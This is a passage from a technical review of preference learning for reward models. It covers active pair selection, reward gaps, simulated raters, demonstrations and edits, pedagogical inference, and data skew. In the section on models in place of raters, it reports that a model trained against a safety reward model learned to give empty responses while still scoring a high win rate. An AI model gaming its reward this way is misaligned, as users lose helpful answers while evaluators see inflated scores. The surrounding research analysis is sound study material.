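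A third method in the experiment separates the two changes. It updates both models after every 64 labels, but draws two responses at random from the 16 that the language model writes for each prompt. The best method picks the two by disagreement within an ensemble of 100 reward estimates. The difference between these two methods is therefore mostly due to the choice of question. (The best method also has a larger final stage in its reward model, but Asghari and colleagues found that a similar change did not help the others.)

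They plot the win rates of all the methods but give no label counts for this comparison. They say that online updating and the choice of question each bring enormous gains. So the tenfold figure can't be credited to active selection alone, and they don't report how much of it remains when the baseline is also online. Online training worked well only after they added a small positive constant to every training signal. Without the constant, performance rose for a while and then collapsed.

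The report's most striking number, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rate w after n labels, with separate values of a and b for each method. They then extended the curves until a million labels with the best method matched a billion with offline training. A billion is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the experiment.

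The projection is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. In it, a 50-fold increase in labels for the best method, from 20,000 to a million, is equivalent to a 5,000-fold increase for offline training. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the best method as for offline training. If it were exactly twice as large, the projected saving would be 500-fold.

### Choosing every pair in advance

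Online methods need raters who can answer throughout training, but many labelling projects send out one fixed list of pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) gives a method for choosing that list. Choosing a fixed list is not active learning as defined here, but the method uses the same kind of calculation as the design rules described earlier.

They prove that when DPO trains a model on n labels, and n is large enough, the model's shortfall from the best achievable one is proportional to

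tr(I Σ⁻¹) / n,

up to constant factors. Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The matrix I measures how much an error in each direction of the model's parameters affects its behaviour, and Σ measures how much the selected pairs reveal about each direction. They also prove that no other way of learning from the same pairs can do much better on average.

Suppose there are two directions, each pair informs one of them, and errors in the first matter nine times as much. If a share s of the labels goes to the first direction, the trace is 9/s + 1/(1 − s). An even split gives 20, and the minimum is 16, at s = 3/4, so 800 labels divided this way give the same weighted error as 1,000 divided evenly. D-optimal design would split the labels evenly because it doesn't account for which parameters matter more. The ideal list of pairs depends on the parameters of the best model,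 which nobody knows beforehand, so Han and colleagues use those of the starting model.

They tested the method on two small language models. For GPT-2-large, which wrote film reviews, they selected 175 comparisons and used a sentiment classifier to measure how positive the reviews were. For Pythia-2.8B, they selected either 50% or 60% of 160,800 comparisons that people had already labelled for Anthropic, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's responses. In both tests, their selection did better than an arbitrary set of the same size. The second test shows that some subsets of a dataset are better than others of the same size, but it used at least 80,400 labels, so it gives little guidance on working with only a few thousand.

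### What there is to choose from

A selection rule helps little if the candidate responses are nearly the same. Asghari and colleagues asked their model whether the sentiment of a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Of all the pairs among its 16 responses, the least informative by their measure was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." When one model writes all the candidates, some of the benefit of active selection may come from skipping near-duplicates like the first pair.

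Oh and colleagues suggest a different reason why random pairs do well in online training. The responses come from the model the labels will improve, so almost any pair is relevant. They add that pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs, and preference training mainly adjusts its style. This is a hypothesis, and they note it may not hold for models much larger than theirs.

The pool in *ActiveUltraFeedback* gives a selection rule a much wider range of rewards to choose from. If the rewards in a pool follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, two random responses differ by 1.1s on average, while the best and worst of 30 differ by 4.1s. The pool also mixes small and large models, so s is probably larger than it would be among responses from one model. The drawback is that 30 models have to answer every prompt. The researchers acknowledge that this takes a lot of computation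 and suggest that future work choose which models to query.

In online training, the choice of comparison also affects which responses can be compared later, because the labels change the model that writes them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using an example with three possible responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. A model that starts by drawing two at random, with repeats allowed, misses the good response 4 times in 9. If it does, the algorithm the paper criticises favours the responses whose difference in reward from the good one is most uncertain. Those are the two bad responses, so it keeps comparing them with each other and learns nothing about the good one.

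They prove that this continues for exp(R/β)/2 rounds with a probability of at least 16%, where R is the largest reward possible under the algorithm's assumptions and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With R = 1 and β = 0.02, that is more than 10²¹ rounds. Pairs drawn uniformly at random from the three responses would include the good one in five rounds out of nine on average.

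Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current version of the model with one from the previous version. Their guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a fixed list of responses and no prompts. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, instead reward the model for writing the kinds of responses that past comparisons have covered poorly, and report consistent gains over other exploration methods. They accept that random variation in a model's responses has worked in practice, but argue that it is inefficient when good responses rarely appear by chance.

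### Near-ties, moderate gaps and wide gaps

Researchers also disagree about how far apart the two responses should be. Zhao and Jun choose near-ties for labelling, *ActiveUltraFeedback* favours wide gaps, and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend moderate differences in reward. They disagree mostly because they want the labels for different purposes.

If the aim is to put every pair in the right order, near-ties need the most labels, for the reasons given in the section on noise. If the aim is to estimate the weights of a reward model, a moderate gap is often best. Suppose two responses differ by t in a single feature whose true weight is 1, so that their rewards also differ by t. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one answer gives about the weight is

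t² p(1 − p), with p = σ(t).

The information in an answer peaks at t = 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. At t = 0.2 the answer is close to a coin flip and carries only 2% of the peak information. At t = 8 the learner can predict the answer almost perfectly, and it carries 5% of the peak. Shen and colleagues apply a similar calculation to the last layer of a neural reward model, and also aim to cover many kinds of response. They report better results than other selection methods on several open models, and say results improved further when the learner could compare responses to different prompts.

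DPO fine-tuning benefits more from pairs with wider reward gaps. Each label raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in an update weighted by 1 − σ(m), where m is the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. Before training, m is zero for every pair, so every label has the same weight. If the better response is chosen with probability p, the average update towards it is proportional to 2p − 1. That is 0.10 for a gap of 0.2 units of reward and 0.96 for a gap of 4, so about ten near-ties move the model as far in the right direction as one pair with a wide gap.

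The same formula may explain why preferring wide gaps did not help Oh and colleagues. Their rule measures the gap by the implicit reward of the model in training, so it picks pairs that the model already separates widely. If m is 3 and the judge's label matches the model's ranking, the force is 0.05, a tenth of its starting value. The label has a large effect only when it contradicts that ranking. *ActiveUltraFeedback* measures the gap with a separate reward model, and the language model that later trains on the pairs starts with an implicit reward gap of zero. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

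Why DeltaUCB also gave the best reward model is less obvious, since a very wide gap carries little information about the weights. It may be partly because DeltaUCB scores each pair by the widest gap that is still plausible, so it also picks responses whose rewards are uncertain. The benchmark may matter too, because RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can tell a good response from flawed ones, and this is easier to learn from clear contrasts than how to rank two good responses.

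### Models in place of raters

The simulated raters in these studies are more predictable than people. Asghari and colleagues' simulator computes a reward for each response and draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry model, so its errors follow exactly the model the learner assumes. It leaves out fatigue, changing standards and disagreement between raters. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* scores each response separately, so a near-tie takes no longer to label than an obvious choice. People may take longer per label and give more careless answers when a rule selects close comparisons.

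Asghari and colleagues defend their simulator by arguing that it learned from real human feedback and is much larger than the model they train. Its choices are therefore more complex than anything the smaller model can reproduce, as human choices would be. This argument addresses how hard the preferences are to learn, but it doesn't show that the simulator makes the kinds of errors humans make.

Using the same model to supply the labels and grade the results can also hide failures. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, Gemma-2B learned from a reward model designed for safety. Its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, with all 16 sampled responses empty by step 500. Its win rate, measured by the same reward model, was still above 70%, even though an assistant that gives empty responses is harmless but not helpful.

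Recorded human labels avoid part of this problem. The Anthropic comparisons that Han and colleagues and Zhao and Jun used contain real human errors, but a recorded dataset has no labels for new responses. *ActiveDPO* needs such labels because its model writes new responses in every round. It treats having people label them each time as too costly, and instead uses a reward model trained on the recorded human labels.

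Few experiments seem to have had people answer an active learner's questions about language-model responses during training. Christiano and colleagues did this for robots and games, where a contractor took three to five seconds per comparison and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Reading two long responses takes much longer. Active selection's advantage over random questions shrinks as answers become noisier, so if people are less consistent than the simulators, it should save fewer labels than these studies report.

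## Examples supplied by people in reward learning

A person who answers a learner's questions contributes one choice at a time. People can also write an example of a good answer, rewrite a poor one, bring a prompt from their own work, or search for responses that the reward model scores too highly.

| What the person supplies | What it tells a reward model | Main cost | Rare cases it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
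| A demonstration | This option beats the others the person could have produced | The skill and time to produce it | Only those within the person's ability |
| An edit of a response | The edited version beats the original | Reading and rewriting | Faults in the response the person sees |
| A prompt | Nothing until someone compares responses to it | Writing it, then labelling | Unusual topics and uses that the person knows |
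| A failure found by searching | The reward model ranks this pair the wrong way round | The search, including searches that find nothing | Those the person thinks to look for |

### What a demonstration is worth

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use a common model of demonstrations that extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to everything the person could have produced. The chance of a particular demonstration d is

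P(d) = exp(β r(d)) / Σ exp(β r(d′)),

where the sum runs over all the possible demonstrations d′, and β measures how reliably people produce what they want.

In the brevity example, suppose a writer can shorten an answer only by leaving things out, and an answer with brevity b loses b²/2 points of accuracy. Apart from a constant, its reward is kb − b²/2, which is highest at b = k. Someone whose k is 3.1 therefore aims for a brevity of 3.1, and their answers scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1/√β.

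With β = 1, one such answer gives as much information about k as four comparisons at c = k, or about eight random ones. In the car-price experiment, crowd workers took about six times as long to choose an example as to answer a question. At that ratio, a demonstration gives more information per minute than random comparisons but less than comparisons at c = k. Writing a full answer probably takes longer than choosing an example.

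People may also demonstrate less reliably than they choose. In most of their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues weight a difference in reward one fiftieth as heavily in a demonstration as in a comparison. They cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. More demonstrations from those drivers would only increase a learner's confidence in the wrong reward. Similarly, someone who can recognise a good proof but can't write one will demonstrate worse proofs than they want.

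### Edits, prompts and failures

An edit produces a preference pair without a separate labelling step, because the person presumably prefers the new version to the old one. The pair also isolates what changed. If an expert removes only one false claim, the two versions differ in little else.

When people supply preference pairs by editing text, the edited version is always the preferred one, and this can mislead a reward model. Suppose a person values a point of brevity at k points of accuracy, where k is 3.1, and makes three cuts. Each cut adds a point of brevity, and they reduce accuracy by 0.5, 1 and 2 points. The Bradley–Terry likelihood of the three pairs is σ(k − 0.5) × σ(k − 1) × σ(k − 2), which keeps rising with k, so the fitted value is 8, the top of the range. This happens because the data include the cuts the person made but none of those they decided against.

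The learner can fill this gap by asking a question. After the person finishes editing, it can propose one more cut that would lower accuracy by four points. If the person refuses, the learner has evidence that k is below 4. Alternatively, it can treat the finished answer as a demonstration, since where the person stopped cutting also gives information about k.

A prompt contains no preference, but it can add topics to the pool that the learner would otherwise never query. A nurse who enters a question from a hospital ward gives the selection rule new comparisons to choose from. Someone still has to label them, and the nurse's prompt doesn't show how common such questions are.

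When someone searches for a failure and finds one, the label that corrects it has an unusually large effect on the reward model. The weighting by 1 − σ(m) described earlier for DPO also applies here, where m is the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. If the model scores a dangerous response three units above a safe one, the label that corrects it has a weight of 0.95, about as much as 20 labels that confirm a correct lead of the same size.

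Searching for failures saves time if people find them faster than they would by reading random responses, counting the time they spend on searches that find nothing. If one response in a thousand is a failure and judging a response takes ten seconds, random reading takes 2.8 hours per failure on average. After retraining, people have to search again because the failures already collected reveal little about the new model's mistakes.

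### Demonstrations first, questions afterwards

Robotics research has tested fairly directly whether supplied examples and learner-chosen questions work well together. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task, and the learner uses the demonstration to form a starting belief about the weights of a linear reward. The learner then selects pairs of movements by volume removal, and the person picks the better one in each pair.

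In simulations with eight runs per task, one demonstration saved between 10 and 25 questions.

| Task | Questions after one demonstration | Questions needed to do as well without one |
|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

These savings are probably optimistic, because an optimiser that knew the true reward produced the demonstrations. Even so, more demonstrations did not always help. Starting with three instead of one was better for the spacecraft, better only in the early stages for driving, and worse for the arm. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, and that several poor ones concentrate the learner's belief around the wrong reward.

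The formula for the starting belief may add to the problem. In both papers it keeps the numerator of the fraction above, exp(β r(d)), and drops the denominator, although the denominator also depends on the unknown weights. In the brevity example, the numerator alone grows with k for any answer with positive brevity, so the belief would peak at k = 8 whatever the person wrote. Capping the size of the weights limits the error in the robot tasks, but each extra demonstration still pulls the belief towards the demonstration's own features, which are not the same as the weights that make it the best choice.

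Palan and colleagues then had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They judged the robot better at the task after the training with questions, and they preferred to train it that way (p = 0.02 for both). They did not rate that method as easier. Several complained about the wait for each question, which took the program about 45 seconds to generate, or 11 minutes for all 15.

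People in the study did better with a mixture of demonstrations and questions than with demonstrations alone. Every participant gave a demonstration, so only the simulations compare the mixture with questions alone.

The researchers chose five demonstrations for one method and one demonstration plus 15 questions for the other because a simulated user got about equally close to the true reward either way. By that measure, each of the four later demonstrations replaced just under four questions, whereas the first had saved ten questions in the earlier simulation of the same task.

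Palan and colleagues also found a way to reduce the harm from a poor demonstration. The learner includes the demonstration as a third option in the next question, and the person ranks all three. The winner takes the demonstration's place in the following question. In simulations that began with a poor demonstration, ten such questions did as well as about 20 ordinary ones for the spacecraft and far more than 25 for driving. The 15 volunteers did not use this version. A developer could similarly keep an edited response in later comparisons until the person ranks another response above it.

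Bıyık and colleagues prove that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it, because the learner does not influence its content. A question can carry more information if the learner chooses it after seeing the demonstration. The result also holds for questions in which the person picks the best of several options. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) recommends the same order.

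The argument is sound for a single question but has a gap for a series, because picking the best next question each time does not always produce the best series. The proof also assumes that the questions don't change the person. Someone who is still working out what they want may give a better demonstration after seeing some options.

Bıyık and colleagues simulated four tasks, with 100 random reward functions each, to compare giving one demonstration before 15 questions with giving it after them. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. Leaving it out was much worse, especially over the first few questions. The order mattered far less than having a good demonstration, which here was the movement with the highest reward for the simulated user in a set of 500,000 pairs.

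It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Palan and colleagues' tasks have rewards with three or four known features, and the 2026 language-model studies in the previous section used models in place of raters. Those studies compare ways of selecting pairs, so they don't show whether an hour of a rater's time is better spent editing responses or answering the learner's questions. A fair trial would give both activities the same number of paid hours, including time spent on unsuccessful searches. It would then test the two resulting reward models on random prompts and, separately, on rare failures that neither group had supplied.

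### What the choice of an example reveals

Suppose a person shows the learner two response lengths they accept, 500 and 510 words. The learner's conclusion should depend on where those examples came from. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) compares three assumptions about their origin.

- *Weak sampling*: chance picks any length, and the person says whether it is acceptable. Every band that contains both lengths then explains the examples equally well.
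- *Strong sampling*: chance picks only from the acceptable lengths. A band of 11 lengths then explains the two examples 84 times as well as a band of 101, because each example has a probability of 1/11 instead of 1/101.
- *Pedagogical sampling*: a teacher picks the examples that will best help the learner. A helpful teacher would show the two ends of the band, so the learner can conclude that it runs from 500 to 510. Two labels then do the work of the four that a version-space learner needs.

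Shafto and colleagues express the third assumption as a pair of formulas, one for the teacher and one for the learner:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the set of examples, h is a hypothesis, and P(h) is the learner's belief in h before it sees any examples. The teacher favours examples that lead the learner to the right hypothesis, and the learner assumes the teacher chose them this way. α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit h, and Shafto and colleagues use α = 1 throughout. Since each formula depends on the other, one way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random and apply them in turn until the results stop changing.

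In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot watches a person walk to a goal and must infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a person who isn't thinking about the robot takes either route with equal probability. If the grass is forbidden, they always take the pavement. Suppose the robot initially assigns equal probability to both rules, then sees the person take the pavement.

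| Times the teacher has adapted to the learner | Chance of taking the pavement when grass is allowed | Robot's belief that grass is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 |

A teacher who wanted to show a robot that walking on the grass is allowed would walk on it, so if the teacher stays on the pavement, the robot takes this as a sign that the grass is off limits. By the same reasoning, a sample answer without bullet points is stronger evidence that bullet points are unwanted if the writer chose it to teach the learner about style.

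Shafto and colleagues found that people do choose examples like this when they can see the concept. They had 18 students teach the position of rectangles on a screen by marking two points for each one. After adjustment for area, 87% of the points inside the rectangles were in the corners, and 97% of the points outside were close to the edge. However, people can't look at their own reward function the way the students could look at the rectangle they were teaching.

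Hadfield-Menell and colleagues extended the idea from examples to behaviour in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As Milli and Dragan describe it, a person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. This gives the person a reason to act informatively and the robot a reason to learn from the person's actions. Someone who doesn't care which route they take may walk on the grass just to show the robot that walking there is allowed.

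### When the person is not teaching

The robot can draw the wrong conclusion if it treats someone's ordinary behavior as teaching. In the grass example, among people who aren't trying to teach, only two thirds of those who take the pavement believe the grass is forbidden. A robot that assumes they are perfect teachers becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, and is wrong a third of the time. Because it is certain, it also has no reason to ask.

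A robot that interprets the route literally arrives at the correct probability, two thirds, and can resolve the remaining uncertainty with one question. If the person was in fact teaching, the only disadvantage of the literal interpretation is that the robot has to ask that question. This is a good reason to interpret supplied examples literally in a mixed protocol, where the learner can ask questions afterwards.

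Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. From best to worst, with ties possible, the combinations rank as follows:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, and the robot reads them literally.
3. The person acts literally, and the robot reads them literally.
4. The person acts literally, and the robot expects teaching.

With a person who teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal robot, because it responds in the best possible way to teaching. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, assuming that teaching improves its results or at least doesn't harm them. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as one that expects teaching, because it responds in the best possible way to a literal person. Mistaking a teacher for a literal person is therefore never worse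 than the opposite mistake. The proof doesn't show which robot is better for a mixed group, since that depends on how many people teach and how well.

Milli and Dragan tested the result on people using data from an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty crowd workers moved through a grid in which each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Some earned points only for their own route. Others also earned a learner's points, and were told that this learner would see their route before moving through a different grid.

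As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its model of teaching had been tuned to these same people's behaviour, which should have given it an advantage.

Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the accuracy of the robot using the teaching model fell to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The robot using the teaching model was still more accurate in the simulation, so real people must also depart from that model in other ways.

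A model that predicts people's behaviour better won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two possible rewards and three behaviours, A, B and C. People with the first reward do A twice and B once, and people with the second do B twice and C four times. One model gets these proportions right. Another wrongly expects the second group to do B twice as often as C.

The accurate model makes the nine observations four times as likely as the rival does. Yet the rival is better at working out people's rewards. A and C reveal the reward under either model, so only B is ambiguous, and the rival is right to treat B as more typical of the second reward. It gives the true rewards behind all nine observations a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 for the accurate model. (The paper prints a lower figure for the rival because of a slip in an exponent.)

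Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) argue that children face a similar trade-off, because teaching helps them learn the intended material quickly but limits the range of hypotheses they consider. A learner that expected a set of supplied failures to be complete could make a similar mistake. If the set contained ten kinds of dangerous advice, the learner would conclude that an eleventh kind was acceptable, because a good teacher would have included it otherwise.

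### Skew in supplied data

Standard reward modeling treats the pairs people supply as if they were drawn at random. Whether this does harm depends partly on why people chose those pairs.

If people choose pairs without regard to which response will win, and the reward model is flexible enough to fit their preferences everywhere, the skew in which pairs they choose does no lasting harm. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that one response beats the other in a given pair, and this doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen. The skew causes problems when the reward model can't fit all of their preferences.

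Suppose a person's k is 5 for everyday questions and 1 for medical ones, but the reward model has only one k. Suppose also that 5% of questions in actual use are medical, and that c is spread evenly from 0 to 8. If the comparisons match those proportions, the fitted k is about 4.8. If people who worry about medical advice supply so many examples that half the comparisons are medical, the fitted k falls to about 3.1. The model then puts about 24% of everyday comparisons in the wrong order, up from about 2%, and about 26% of medical ones, down from about 48%.

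A developer who knows the true proportions can undo the shift by weighting each medical comparison one nineteenth as much as an everyday one. This restores the everyday accuracy but loses the improvement on medical questions. Using a separate k for medical questions is better, because the supplied examples then improve the medical estimate without affecting the everyday one.

Skew does more damage when the choice of examples depends on the preference label, as it does with edits, where the edited version is always labelled as preferred. The failures people submit can also share an accidental feature. If every dangerous response is long and every safe one is short, the reward model may learn to penalise length. Adding long, safe responses to the same prompts would show that length is not the problem.

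In the robot study by Palan and colleagues, real people gave all the demonstrations on a single layout of the table. In one of the test layouts the obstacle was closer to the robot, and several robots trained only on demonstrations didn't try to reach the target. The learner had given too much weight to avoiding the obstacle, and nothing in the demonstrations had corrected it.

People's examples also tend to come in groups. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught regular expressions (patterns that match some strings of text and not others) by giving matching and non-matching examples. The examples were clustered rather than independent, and their order carried information. The paper reports that a learner can benefit greatly from using the clusters.

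A learner that ignores the clusters will overestimate how much evidence it has. Suppose 1,000 supplied examples come in groups of ten, and the correlation within each group is 0.5. By a standard formula from survey statistics, they are worth about as much as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 182, independent examples. Clusters can also make a reward model look better than it is. If the developer sets aside random examples for testing, most of them will come from the same groups as examples in the training data. Setting aside all the examples from some contributors gives a more accurate test.

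Supplied examples can't show how often a failure occurs, because people went looking for failures. To estimate the rate, a developer still needs labels on randomly drawn responses, however many examples people have supplied.
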